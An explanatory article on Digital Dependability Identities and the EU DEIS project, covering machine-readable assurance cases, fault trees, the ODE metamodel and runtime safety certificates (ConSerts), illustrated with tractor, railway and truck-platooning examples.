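# Digital Dependability Identities and the EU DEIS project

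## What is a Digital Dependability Identity, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A Digital Dependability Identity (DDI) is a machine-readable package of information that accompanies a component or system throughout its life. It records its safety, security and reliability guarantees, the evidence for them, and the conditions under which they hold. Six researchers proposed the idea in 2015. They worked at Fraunhofer IESE (a German research institute for software engineering), the University of Hull, the Austrian engineering company AVL List, and Siemens. From 2017 to 2019, a larger group developed it in the EU-funded DEIS project (Dependability Engineering Innovation for Cyber-Physical Systems).

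### Systems that nobody can analyse in advance

A cyber-physical system consists of computers that sense and control physical things, and it often connects to other such systems while in use. In *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* (2015), Mario Trapp, one of the six proposers, gives the example of cars that connect at a crossroads and manage the traffic together, which no single car could do. He points out that the carmaker cannot know during development which other vehicles its car will meet, or what they will be like.

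People who rely on such systems need them to be dependable, a term that covers safety, reliability, availability and security. These properties can conflict. For example, a train that never leaves the platform is safe but not available.

The established way of approving safety-critical systems does not suit this situation. According to Trapp, all existing methods assume that engineers have specified the system completely before they assess it, and that it behaves predictably. Safety standards rest on the same assumptions. Under IEC 61508, a general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, developers must identify and evaluate every possible interaction between hardware and software. The standard also prohibits dynamic reconfiguration, such as moving software to other hardware when a fault occurs. Trapp considers the principle reasonable, since one can only certify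 what one knows and understands, but the makers of open systems cannot meet it.

Certifying each system separately does not solve the problem either, because many faults appear only when engineers put the systems together. Manufacturers also cannot test every combination. *WAP: Digital Dependability Identities* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the DDI, describes the possible configurations of a cyber-physical system as unknown and potentially infinite. The paper reports that this already limited farm machinery. Some implements could take over a tractor's speed and steering, but only in fixed pairs of machines that the manufacturers had analysed together beforehand.

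The second half of the problem arises earlier, during development. A car or a train contains parts from many companies, and the integrator (the company that builds the whole) has to assemble a safety argument from what its suppliers deliver. The suppliers use different tools and methods, and Schneider and colleagues thought it unrealistic to force a single methodology on all of them. They also note that a company in the car industry may have to assure more than a thousand variants of a powertrain control system in a year. In railways, the European Train Control System has equipment on board the train and beside the track. *DEIS* (Armengaud, Macher and colleagues, 2017) explains that the two often come from different vendors, although each must meet its own share of the safety requirements.

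Even within one company, the documents may not fit together. Engineers traditionally wrote safety arguments as free text, which *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) describes as often ambiguous, badly structured and hard to cross-reference. Diagrams made the arguments clearer, but according to *Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps* (2021), a fundamental problem is that models of the safety argument have no formal link to the models that supply its evidence. As a result, when an engineer changes a failure analysis, software cannot identify which claims depend on it.

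### Hazards, fault trees and assurance cases

Safety work starts from hazards, which are situations that can lead to harm. One hazard in the 2015 paper is a tractor accelerating by itself from a standstill while working with a baler, a machine that gathers hay or straw into bales. Engineers then give the safety requirement that addresses the hazard an integrity level, which grades how rigorously they must meet it. Under the agricultural standard ISO 25119, the level depends on how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could still control the situation, and how often people are exposed to it. Schneider and colleagues rate the self-accelerating tractor as life-threatening and uncontrollable. Close to housing, where bystanders are exposed for 1 to 10% of the operating time, the requirement gets level d. In more remote places, where exposure is 0.1 to 1%, the less strict level c is enough.

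Engineers often draw a fault tree to find out how a hazard could come about. The diagram has the unwanted event at the top and individual faults at the bottom, connected by AND and OR gates. *Model-Based Reliability and Safety* (Höfig, Joanni and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a real industrial display, anonymised for publication, that uses satellite positioning and sensors to show the situation around a system. The display loses all position data only if both signals fail, so an AND gate joins the two faults. It loses part of the data if either signal fails, so that tree needs an OR gate. Engineers look in particular for the minimal cut sets, which *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) defines as the smallest combinations of faults that explain the top event. Total loss has one such set, containing both faults. Partial loss has two, each containing one fault, so a single failure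 is enough to cause it.

Engineers use an assurance case to establish that a system is safe enough, because a fault tree does not do so by itself. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement. When that requirement is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case, and regulators in the nuclear, defence, aviation and railway industries commonly require one. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), following the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, divides an assurance case into top-level claims, an argument that supports them, and the evidence and explicit assumptions on which the argument rests. For the position display, the claim might be that total loss of data is sufficiently rare. The argument would be that two independent signals must fail at once, and the fault tree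 would be part of the evidence.

A supplier can only argue that its component has certain properties, whereas an operating company has to argue that the whole system is acceptably safe where the company will use it. The DDI is an attempt to let the operating company build its argument on the supplier's.

### The 2015 proposal

Daniel Schneider, Mario Trapp, Yiannis Papadopoulos, Eric Armengaud, Marc Zeller and Kai Höfig presented the Digital Dependability Identity (DDI) at the International Symposium on Software Reliability Engineering. They define a DDI as an "analyzable, composable and potentially executable" model of how dependable a component or system is. Analyzable means that software can compute with the model, and composable means that an integrator can build a system's DDI partly from the DDIs of its components. A system can evaluate an executable DDI while it is operating.

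The name comes from an analogy with digital identity, which a 2005 book by Phillip Windley defines as the data that uniquely describes a person or thing and contains information about its relationships. A DDI does the same for a component's dependability. It describes how faults spread through the component, what the component requires of the things it interacts with, and how much others can trust it. Schneider and colleagues call it a "living" assurance case because engineers create it during design, issue it when they release the component, and keep it up to date for as long as the component exists.

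The authors set three requirements for DDIs and named three things that someone would have to build, roughly one for each requirement.

The first requirement is that companies can exchange dependability information without adopting each other's methods. The common format has to be expressive enough for an integrator to work with, and should still let a supplier hide design details it wants to protect. The proposed format was the Open Dependability Exchange (ODE) metamodel, a published definition of which elements a model may contain and how they may be linked. It was intended to let companies translate their existing fault trees and safety cases into it.

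The second is efficient assurance along the supply chain. A supplier should be able to generate a DDI from data already in its tools, and the integrator should be able to load it into its own tools. When a design changes, or when a company wants to reuse a component in another product variant, software should help engineers find the parts of the argument they must revisit.

The tools planned for this purpose included an algorithm that distributes integrity levels across a proposed design, so that an integrator can tell each supplier how strict its requirements are. The promise was that the finished system would meet its requirements if every basic component met its own and the model's assumptions about which failures are independent were true. Those assumptions are easy to get wrong. Höfig and colleagues warn engineers not to simply duplicate the failure model of a redundant part without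 carefully searching for causes that could disable both copies.

The third requirement concerns safe integration in the field, for which Schneider and colleagues distinguished two situations. In the slower one, a manufacturer uses a central registry to look up the DDIs of systems already in use and checks whether its new product can join them. In the faster one, systems connect without warning and must check automatically whether they can work together safely, so each carries its DDI on board with software to evaluate it. The evaluation should also determine how far the systems need to restrict their functions to stay safe.

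All three parts were still under development when the paper appeared, so it demonstrated a forerunner, the Conditional Safety Certificate (ConSert), whose safety guarantees hold only if listed conditions are met in operation. The paper used the tractor and baler as an example and described the ConSert as an "embryonic" implementation that covered only safety.

### What was new and what the partners already had

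The paper does not claim to have invented modular safety analysis, which it traces back to the 1990s, or the safety case. It claims novelty for the DDI as a single framework that covers a system's whole life and works in a realistic supply chain, and it names the requirements as its main conceptual contribution. The paper is therefore best read as a research programme with a worked example. Most of the ideas came from earlier work by the people involved.

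Fraunhofer IESE contributed the conditional certificates (ConSerts). Schneider and Trapp (2013), in *Conditional safety certification of open adaptive systems*, had already shown how to specify them, turn them into models, and evaluate those models while a system is operating. Schneider's doctoral thesis, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems* (2014), covers the same subject. The idea of postponing part of the certification until the system is running is older. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) credits the computer scientist John Rushby with "runtime certification" in 2008 and places ConSerts in the same line of work.

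HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies) is a method and tool that automates much of the failure analysis. Engineers describe how each component can fail, and the tool combines these descriptions with a model of the system to produce fault trees. It also produces failure mode and effects analyses, which are tables listing how parts can fail and the effects of each failure. Papadopoulos conceived the method during doctoral research at York, and Hull has developed it since 2001, according to *HiP-HOPS*, a case study for REF, the UK's national assessment of university research.

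Component fault trees are another approach to the same task. Bernhard Kaiser, Peter Liggesmeyer and Oliver Mäckel introduced them in 2003, and Zeller and Höfig worked with them at Siemens. Each component has its own small tree, with inputs and outputs through which failures pass, whereas in a classic analysis engineers draw a separate tree through the entire system for each unwanted event. Because the component trees connect along the same interfaces as the components, they are a natural building block for a DDI.

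Höfig and colleagues, a team from Siemens and Bosch with DEIS funding, compared classic fault trees with component fault trees on two industrial systems. They found that a change to one component stayed within that component's tree, and that teams could use the interfaces to ask each other about failures they had overlooked. However, authorities still expect classic fault trees, and the one the team generated from the component trees was hard to read, though logically identical to the hand-drawn version. The team also thought it very risky to reuse a component's tree in a new system without rethinking it. These are engineers' observations from two cases, and the team says it is hard to prove one modelling technique better than another.

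The University of York, which was not among the institutions behind the 2015 paper, joined for DEIS and brought expertise in assurance cases. Its researchers created the Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way to diagram safety arguments. Wei and colleagues also describe themselves as principal contributors to the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM). SACM is an industry standard for machine-readable assurance cases, and it became the basis of the DDI.

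### The DEIS project

AVL List in Graz coordinated DEIS under grant agreement 732242 of Horizon 2020, then the EU's research programme. The project ran from 1 January 2017 to 31 December 2019 with a budget of €4,889,290, all from the EU, according to data from CORDIS (the European Commission's register of research projects) republished in Opendata, web and dolomites' *Dependability Engineering Innovation for CPS*. The final report on CORDIS confirms the end date.

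The project page of Politecnico di Milano, one of the partners, gives a different start date, 1 July 2017, and a length of 36 months, which would put the end in mid-2020. The start date is almost certainly a mistake, because the university reported in a news item on 18 January 2017 that the project had started that month.

Ten organisations shared the money:

| Partner | Country | EU contribution |
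|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Germany | €927,053 |
| AVL List (coordinator) | Austria | €614,075 |
| Fraunhofer | Germany | €611,852 |
| University of Hull | United Kingdom | €553,678 |
| University of York | United Kingdom | €475,106 |
| Politecnico di Milano | Italy | €415,336 |
| Ideas & Motion | Italy | €381,875 |
| GM Global Propulsion Systems Torino | Italy | €354,125 |
| Portable Medical Technology | Ireland | €324,312 |
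| Dundalk Institute of Technology | Ireland | €231,875 |

The five companies together received a little over half of the total, which fits the project's aim of trying out its methods on industrial products.

The first three of the four steps in the work plan on CORDIS closely follow the 2015 paper. First, the partners would define the ODE metamodel as a universal format for DDIs. Second, they would build a framework for creating and combining DDIs during development, including tools to convert existing models. Third, they would build a framework for evaluating DDIs in the field, both when a new system is about to join others and on board the systems themselves.

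The fourth step was to apply the results in four use cases. Two came from the car industry: a system that monitors the driver's physical condition, and a driving simulator for testing automated functions. The third was about how makers of different parts of a railway system exchange safety information, and the fourth was about an app that helps cancer doctors make clinical decisions.

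## What does a DDI contain, and how do companies combine them during development?

Engineers write a DDI in the Open Dependability Exchange (ODE) metamodel, which was only a proposal in 2015. The DEIS partners produced two versions of it. *Engineering Framework for the Generation and Integration of Digital Dependability Identities*, a DEIS white paper, describes the second, ODEv2. The paper dates from while the project was still running, and much of the automation it describes was still only planned.

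According to Fraunhofer IESE's *Digital Dependability Identity*, the partners specified ODE in Ecore, a language for defining metamodels, and exported it to common file formats such as XML.

### The argument at the centre

A DDI is built around an assurance case written in the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), an Object Management Group standard. DEIS chose SACM partly because using an existing standard might help companies accept DDIs, and partly because SACM lets engineers divide an argument into modules. The first version of ODE placed the SACM packages alongside the hazard analyses and other models. ODEv2 puts the assurance case at the top and attaches the other models to it.

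A SACM assurance case consists of argument, artifact and terminology packages. The argument package holds the claims, which engineers break down into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly. The artifact package records that evidence. For a hazard analysis, it can record when engineers did it, who took part and which technique they used. The terminology package defines the words used in the claims, and these definitions connect the claims to data in a model.

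DEIS illustrates this with the claim "Hazard H1 is sufficiently mitigated". The word "Hazard" points to a general definition of a hazard. "H1" points to this hazard's entry in the project's hazard log, which may describe its causes and consequences. "Sufficiently mitigated" is a reusable phrase, and engineers can attach an explanation of its meaning.

These links can be weak or strong. A weak link is text that names the other model. It keeps working when the other model changes, but somebody has to look up the information. A strong link contains a query that software runs to fetch the value from the model, and automatic checking depends on strong links.

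### The models behind the argument

ODEv2 has packages for the models that serve as evidence:

| Subject | What the package holds |
|---|---|
| Design | Systems, their functions, and the ports and signals that connect them |
| Hazards and requirements | Hazards, risk ratings, safety requirements, and the standards and integrity levels that apply |
| Failure logic | Fault trees, minimal cut sets, failure mode and effects analyses, and Markov chains (models of how a system moves between states, such as working and failed) |
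| Security threats | Attackers, their goals, the weaknesses they exploit, and countermeasures |

The packages also define how these models relate to each other. For example, software can trace a function in the design to the hazards it could lead to, and each hazard to the failures behind it. ODEv2 allows any number of failures per hazard. The first version allowed only one, so engineers had to add an intermediate failure whenever a combination of failures caused a hazard.

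All these packages hold data about the product but no instructions for using that data. A claim about a failure rate may link to the right fault tree, but the link doesn't specify which number software should read or what to compare it with. DEIS therefore planned a further package for certification activities, the steps an engineer takes to show that a claim holds.

Each activity would have a plain-language description and a formal version that a computer can run. The plain-language description is needed because the engineers who define and review activities are seldom experts in formal languages, and people who use the results need to understand how the software reached them. A separate mapping would connect the general terms in an activity to the names each company uses in its own models. One modelling language may call the link between two parts a "Connector", while another calls it a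 "Propagation".

### How a DDI passes between companies

Before exchanging DDIs with suppliers, the integrator divides its system into components and leaves placeholders in its assurance case for the suppliers' arguments. It then puts everything a supplier needs to develop a component independently into a DDI. The DDI specifies the required functions, the interfaces to the rest of the system, and safety requirements such as a maximum failure rate.

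The supplier imports the specification into its own tools. DEIS envisaged that software would then generate an empty model with the right inputs and outputs, possibly with placeholders for the evidence the supplier must deliver.

This step requires tools that can read ODE as well as write it. DEIS defined a translation in both directions between ODE and HiP-HOPS, the failure analysis tool from Hull. It also described how to convert models into ODE through HiP-HOPS from SysML, a common language for designing systems, and from two similar languages, but the tools could not convert them back.

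When the component is ready, the supplier exports a DDI for it. At the time of the white paper, an engineer selected the models for export by hand, and DEIS wanted to automate most of that work.

A supplier can protect its trade secrets in two ways. It can use a SACM package interface to publish selected claims, evidence or terms while hiding the rest of the package from the integrator. It can also withhold its fault trees and share only the minimal cut sets, which list the combinations of faults that would disable the component.

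An integrator has to take more on trust when a supplier reveals less. SACM lets the supplier add claims about how reliable its other claims are, but the integrator has to trust these too. DEIS describes no technical safeguard, such as a digital signature, to show that nobody has altered the DDI in transit. The integrator also has to trust the supplier's cut sets, because it can calculate with them but cannot retrace the analysis to look for a cause that the supplier missed.

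Finally, the integrator inserts the supplier's argument into the placeholder and rechecks its system-level claims. A SACM "binding" joins the two arguments and can include reasons why they fit together. The companies' failure models don't have to be directly connected, at least initially, so one company can use HiP-HOPS while another uses component fault trees. The exchange repeats as the design develops, and the tools could summarise the changes in each revised DDI.

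### A train control example

For example, the European Train Control System's safety specification, Subset-091, limits the failure rate of the trusted part of the trackside functions to 0.67 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one failure in 1.5 billion hours. According to DEIS, experts normally check this by hand.

In a DDI, the terms in the claim point to the models, so the software can look up the hazard, get its failure rate from the failure model, and check whether the rate exceeds the target.

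Suppose that the trackside equipment consists of three independent parts and that a failure of any one of them causes the hazard. An OR gate joins the three failures in the fault tree. If each part has a constant failure rate, the rates add up, so the requirement is:

λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ ≤ 0.67 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

The following part rates are illustrative. If each of the three parts has a rate of 0.2 × 10⁻⁹, the total is 0.6 × 10⁻⁹ and the claim holds. If one supplier switches to a part with a rate of 0.3 × 10⁻⁹, the total rises to 0.7 × 10⁻⁹ and the claim fails, although the other two parts have not changed. The integrator could reject the new part or ask the other two suppliers to lower their combined rate to 0.37 × 10⁻⁹.

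The sum is only meaningful if the rates apply under the same conditions. In an example from DEIS, the target is 2 FIT at 40 °C (one FIT is one failure per billion hours), and a supplier offers a component with 3 FIT at 30 °C. The component is easy to reject because it misses the target even at the lower temperature, and electronic parts generally fail more often when they are hotter.

A component with 1.5 FIT at 30 °C would be below the target, but it might not achieve that rate at 40 °C. The software therefore has to compare the conditions as well as the rates. DEIS also lists vibration, electromagnetic interference and assumptions about how the driver reacts to certain events.

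### What the automatic checks establish

*Automated Evidence Analysis of Safety Arguments Using Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Zeller and Schneider, 2019) describes software that automates this kind of check for the train control system. The software uses the links between the safety argument and the evidence models to check whether the evidence for each safety requirement is valid. It runs scripts that encode the steps an engineer would otherwise do by hand. According to *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020), the method drew on component fault trees and on documentation of the evidence's life cycle.

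Reich, Zeller and Schneider say the scripts eliminate human error, which is too strong. A script will not skip a step or copy a number incorrectly, but a person has to write it, and any mistake in it will recur each time it runs. This is a good reason for the plain-language descriptions DEIS planned, which help reviewers confirm that a formal procedure does what its author intended.

In *Argument-Driven Safety Engineering of a Generic Infusion Pump with Digital Dependability Identities*, Reich, Frey and colleagues (2020) tested whether the format can hold a complete set of safety information from another field, medical devices. They used the public safety documentation of a generic infusion pump, a machine that delivers fluids such as drugs into a patient's body, and connected the safety argument to models of the hazards, architecture, requirements and validation. They concluded that DDIs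 can capture the relevant safety aspects of the pump, which supports the claim that ODE is not specific to vehicles and railways. The study is weaker evidence about supply chains, because the researchers worked from public documents and real suppliers often withhold details.

DEIS makes the much larger claim that an integrated system is "successfully argued to be adequately dependable" if software can build the argument from the merged DDIs without errors or missing references. The integrator first writes a general claim with blanks in it, for example that a system X has some property. The software then fills in the name of the actual system and uses the suppliers' DDIs to add supporting claims about each of its parts.

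The procedure checks only links and numbers, so that conclusion does not follow. It would detect a fault tree that a supplier had left out or a trackside failure rate that was too high, but not a hazard that nobody had identified. The software fills in claims from the models it receives, and a hazard missing from those models leaves no claim unfilled. If engineers overlooked a fourth trackside part with a rate of 0.2 × 10⁻⁹, the software would still calculate 0.6 × 10⁻⁹ and accept the claim, although the true total would be 0.8 × 10⁻⁹. It would also accept a failure rate based on poor test data.

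Engineers can use a DDI to address some of these doubts. It can include confidence arguments, which give reasons to believe the list of assumptions is complete, according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*. Wei and colleagues write that SACM also lets engineers record counter-arguments, for which older notations have no specific symbol. Someone still has to judge whether these arguments are convincing. Elsewhere in the white paper, DEIS is more cautious and expects an engineer to step in during development when a decision is too difficult to automate.

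### Unfinished parts of the format

DEIS concedes that ODE remains "a quite complex metamodel", even after some simplification in the second version. SACM adds to the difficulty because it has no graphical notation, which Wei and colleagues say makes building models tedious and error-prone. They recommend that engineers draw their arguments in the established Goal Structuring Notation and let software convert them to SACM.

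The package for certification activities was a larger gap, because DEIS had neither developed nor selected a language for it when the white paper appeared. DEIS planned to reuse parts of a metamodel from AMASS, another European project. That metamodel could describe engineering processes and safety standards but partly overlapped with SACM.

The project's public software relies on scripts instead. DEIS's *DDI Scripting Tools* provide scripts, written in Epsilon, a family of languages for working with models, that create, integrate, validate and evaluate DDIs. Scripts can do much of what the planned package was meant to do, but they are program code, which is hard for the engineers DEIS had in mind to review.

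Marc Zeller and colleagues described the format again in *Open Dependability Exchange Metamodel* (2023). The abstract lists architecture, hazard and risk analysis, failure logic and safety requirements. It gives no sign that the DEIS partners had completed the format's coverage of certification activities or further developed its coverage of security, as it mentions neither.

### Attacks and failures in one tree

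A safety analysis that leaves out security can miss causes of a hazard. One DEIS use case was a system that monitors a driver's health and can steer the car to a safe place if the driver falls ill. A technical fault or an attacker who tampers with the driver's heart-rate data could make the car take over when the driver is well.

Security engineers analyse such cases with attack trees. The attacker's goal is at the top, the steps towards it are below, and AND and OR gates connect them. Because a fault tree has the same structure, ODEv2 uses the same elements for both. Each node is a general "cause", which can refer to a failure or to a "security violation", the effect of an attack on the system. In principle, one tree can therefore show both ways the car might take over wrongly.

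A common structure does not specify how safety and security affect each other. For example, encryption protects a message but may delay it for longer than a safety requirement allows. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), a survey, found that methods combining safety and security merged existing techniques without adding new operators for such interactions. It questioned whether the resulting models can express these interactions properly.

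The two kinds of tree also use different quantities. A fault tree may contain the average time until a part fails, whereas the success of an attack depends on the attacker's skill and resources. So in the train example, an integrator could not simply add an attack to the failure rates.

In 2025, Grechi, de Oliveira and colleagues found in *Integrating Attack-Fault Trees in the ODE Metamodel to Support Safety and Security* that ODEv2 only partly supports attack trees, although DEIS had stated that the format could represent them. An engineer can include the security violation that results from an attack, but cannot make the attack itself a node or use gates to break it down into steps.

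Grechi and colleagues found other gaps by comparing ODEv2 with ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. The format has no element for a threat and does not link a security requirement to the property it protects, such as confidentiality. Security engineers must also describe harm through the hazards and failures of the safety analysis, which makes it hard to assess security by itself.

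That last gap conflicts with how DEIS wanted companies to work. DEIS recommended a separate process for security risks because some, such as the theft of personal data, require action even when nobody could be physically hurt. Only those that could also cause physical harm would go on to the safety assessment.

Grechi and colleagues propose six changes to the security package. An attack becomes a type of failure, so engineers can place it in a tree. They can also divide it into smaller attacks. The separate element for security violations is removed. A "threat scenario" replaces the attacker's goal and has a category, such as spoofing or tampering, from STRIDE, Microsoft's classification of threats. A new type of hazard, the "damage scenario", describes the resulting harm. Each security requirement also includes the property it protects.

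Grechi and colleagues tried the extension on an invented example, an automated car that brakes for no reason and causes a rear collision. The cause could be a blurred camera image or a malicious software update, delivered over the network or from a USB stick. For the USB attack, the attacker must also get into the car, either by forcing a door or by copying the key's signal. The extended format can show all of this in a single tree. The tree omits that the cameras and laser sensors can back each other up, so it shows what engineers can express in the format but does not assess how dangerous the car would be. The researchers left a notation for drawing such trees, and a method for using the extension, to future work.

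## How can systems use DDIs to decide in operation whether they may work together?

When a farmer couples a tractor to a baler, or two trucks meet on a motorway, the systems must compare their DDIs themselves because no safety engineer is there to do it. Each system therefore carries a runtime DDI, which is much smaller than the design-time DDI because Reich and colleagues keep only what a system needs to check its safety conditions and respond when they change. DEIS used Conditional Safety Certificates (ConSerts), the forerunner from the 2015 paper, as the core of this runtime form.

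### How a ConSert works

A ConSert contains several guarantees, usually ranked from best to worst, and the conditions for each. Safety experts or an authorised body check the argument behind every guarantee by hand during development. In operation, the system therefore only has to determine which of the approved guarantees currently hold, rather than construct a safety argument.

A guarantee depends on two kinds of condition. A demand is a safety property that the system needs from another system, for example that a tractor will not accelerate by itself. Runtime evidence is a yes-or-no check made during operation, such as whether the outside temperature is within a permitted range. AND and OR gates combine these conditions into a Boolean function that determines whether the guarantee holds.

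The evaluation starts with the systems that don't depend on any others. They check their own runtime evidence and report which guarantees they can give. The systems that depend on them then compare these guarantees with their own demands, and so on up to the application the user wants to run.

A combination of safe systems is not necessarily safe. For example, two position signals meant to back each other up may both come from the same receiver. Schneider and colleagues introduced runtime evidence partly for this reason, since it can also cover properties of the combination. However, engineers must anticipate the problem and include a check for it.

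### The tractor and the baler

In the 2015 example, a farmer owns a tractor and a round baler that can control the tractor's speed and steering. A scanner on the front of the tractor measures the row of cut hay or straw ahead so the baler can choose the best speed and path. When the bale is big enough, the tractor stops and the baler ejects it.

The baler's manufacturer doesn't know which tractor the farmer will use. Schneider and colleagues assume the industry has agreed that whoever makes the application, in this case the baler, is responsible for the whole automated system. That company analyses the hazards of the combination, such as the tractor accelerating or steering by itself, and bases its demands on the tractor on that analysis.

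The baler's ConSert has three levels:

- The highest level allows full automation everywhere.
- The middle level allows full automation only in certain areas, or automation with some restrictions.
- The default level is always available but allows very little. For example, the baler may not steer the tractor or make it accelerate from a standstill.

The integrity level required for preventing self-acceleration depends on the location (d near housing, c in remote places), and the baler can use satellite positioning and a map to find out which applies. If we leave out all the other hazards, the three guarantees might look like this:

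- Full automation everywhere = the tractor guarantees level d
- Full automation in remote areas = the tractor guarantees level c AND the location check confirms a remote area
- Restricted operation = always true

A tractor that can guarantee only level c could then work with full automation in a remote field. Near a village, the location check would fail and the baler would fall back to restricted operation. Without the check, the manufacturer would have to require level d everywhere, and a farmer with this tractor could never use the full functions.

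The location check must itself be reliable, which Schneider and colleagues assume for the example. If the map omitted a new housing estate, the baler would accept the weaker guarantee in a place where bystanders are likely.

To start work, the farmer couples the machines, mounts the scanner and selects the baling application on a screen in the cab. The machines connect and then evaluate their ConSerts, ending with the baling application's. The screen shows the result, and the farmer can hand over control if the checks succeed.

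### The safe distance between two trucks

Reich and colleagues (2020) applied ConSerts to a platoon of two trucks, which drive close together to reduce air resistance and save fuel. A person drives the lead truck, and software controls the follower's acceleration and braking because human drivers react too slowly to keep such a short distance safely.

The software needs a definition of a safe distance. Reich and colleagues took theirs from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated driving that Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye published in 2017:

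d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2c

Here v is the follower's speed, u is the leader's speed and t is the follower's reaction time. The formula assumes that the follower accelerates at rate a until it reacts and then brakes at rate b, while the leader brakes at rate c. The first three terms add up to the follower's stopping distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

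As an illustration, assume that both trucks are travelling at 22 m/s (about 79 km/h), with a = 1 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and c = 6 m/s²:

| Part of the calculation | Reaction time 0.5 s | Reaction time 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the original speed before reacting | 11.0 m | 22.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.1 m | 0.5 m |
| Follower's braking distance | 50.6 m | 52.9 m |
| Leader's braking distance, subtracted | −40.3 m | −40.3 m |
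| Safe distance | 21.4 m | 35.1 m |

The reaction time includes the delay in the radio link between the trucks, which can increase in rain, for example. With these values, each additional tenth of a second requires about 2.7 m more distance. When radio contact deteriorates, the follower must drop back or leave the platoon. If it drops back too far, it no longer benefits from the reduced air resistance that was the reason for the platoon.

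Engineers could avoid measurement by assuming the worst case for every value. For instance, Reich and colleagues mention assuming that the leader never brakes harder than 9.81 m/s². Using that figure instead of 6 m/s² increases the safe distance in the example from 21.4 m to 37.1 m, and the trucks would have to keep that distance even when the leader could not brake that hard. Measuring a value in operation can shorten the distance, but the measurement must be as trustworthy as the hazard requires.

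### From the safety goal to the ConSerts

The hazard is that the actual distance falls below the safe distance. Reich and colleagues rate it ASIL D, the strictest integrity level in the automotive safety standard ISO 26262. The safety goal of keeping a safe distance during platooning applies to the platoon as a whole, because it concerns the distance between trucks.

They then used a variant of component fault trees to find how the trucks could violate this goal. The software might calculate too short a reaction, acceleration or braking distance for the follower, or too long a braking distance for the leader. The follower might also fail to keep the distance the software calculated.

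The engineers then developed a safety concept with a measure against each of these failures. They chose to monitor the speeds of both trucks and to assume the worst case for acceleration and braking. They divided the reaction time into computing time, for which they also assumed the worst case, and radio delay, which the follower monitors.

Finally, they divided the safety concept between the trucks. The follower has overall responsibility because only it can bring the platoon into a safe state if the radio link fails. The leader supplies its speed, which it can measure better than the follower can from behind. Reich and colleagues recommend having few such services and demands between systems, because manufacturers have to agree on each one.

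This produced a ConSert for each truck:

| Truck | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Reported speed is wrong by at most 2 km/h | The wheel-speed measurement and a separate calculation from engine speed both work |
| Leader | Reported speed is wrong by at most 4 km/h | The calculation from engine speed works |
| Follower | Safe platooning at a short distance | Leader's speed error is at most 2 km/h, radio delay is below 300 ms, and the follower's own speed measurement works |
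| Follower | Safe platooning at a medium distance | As above, but a speed error of up to 4 km/h is acceptable |

Each truck also has a default level with no useful guarantee, under which platooning is not possible.

If the leader's wheel-speed measurement fails, the leader can guarantee only the 4 km/h limit, so the follower switches from a short to a medium distance. The follower needs more room because a leader that is slower than it reports can stop sooner than the follower expects. In the example with a reaction time of 0.5 s, the safe distance increases to about 23.4 m when allowing for an error of 2 km/h, and to about 25.4 m when allowing for 4 km/h. The trucks lose some of the fuel saving but can stay together.

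If the radio delay exceeds 300 ms, the follower has to end the platoon, because both of its useful guarantees depend on that limit. Engineers could add a guarantee that permits a longer delay at a larger distance, but they would have to add it and have it certified before the trucks go into service.

The follower also cannot respond to a condition that the ConSert omits. For example, none of the checks in the table would detect a car cutting in between the trucks. The safety concept explicitly requires the engineers to have identified all relevant failures, and the evidence for this is their own failure analysis. Any failure missing from that analysis will also be missing from the ConSert.

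Reich and colleagues show that engineers can derive ConSerts step by step from a design-time DDI. They report no trial with real or simulated trucks, so the example doesn't establish how well the trucks would change levels in traffic.

### Agreeing on what a guarantee means

Trucks from different manufacturers can compare guarantees and demands only if the manufacturers use the same definitions. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, the introduction to its 2022 online handbook on ConSerts, explains how the institute's software compares them. The guarantee and the demand must concern the same type of service, and their values must be compatible. A lead truck that guarantees a speed error of at most 2 km/h therefore also satisfies a demand for at most 4 km/h.

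The software can compare names and numbers, but it cannot determine whether two manufacturers mean the same thing by them. One might define the speed error as the largest possible error and the other as the average. The comparison would then succeed even though the leader did not provide what the follower needed.

Schneider and colleagues concluded that each industry has to standardise its safety properties, the evaluation procedure, and any runtime evidence that systems must exchange. Agriculture was further along because it already had a standard for how tractors and implements communicate. That standard covered what the functions do, but the baler's manufacturer still knew nothing about how safe those functions were. Fraunhofer IESE expects standards organisations to define the missing terms. Until they are defined, ConSerts are of little use between companies, even with good software.

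### How much safety work could move into operation?

ConSerts leave most of the safety work with engineers. Armengaud and colleagues described in 2017 how systems might gradually take over more of it:

1. With runtime certificates such as ConSerts, engineers complete the assurance case in advance. The system only resolves specific open questions, which the paper calls "known unknowns".
2. With safety cases at runtime, the system also carries out predefined tests to obtain evidence that is still missing.
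3. With verification and validation models at runtime, the system can change the tests themselves, including the criteria for passing them.
4. With hazard and risk analysis at runtime, the system can revise its safety goals when it meets a situation that the engineers had not considered.

Armengaud and colleagues called the last step "today hardly conceivable". Even in the two steps before it, people would still set the safety goals.

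The ConSerts that DEIS developed remain on the first step. Engineers have already rated the risks of both kinds of location, so when the baler enters a remote field, it only determines which rating applies rather than reassessing the risks itself. This limits what the system can adapt to, but it also means that human experts have examined every guarantee before anyone relies on it. A certification body would probably accept this more easily than a machine that sets its own safety goals.

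### Uncertain measurements

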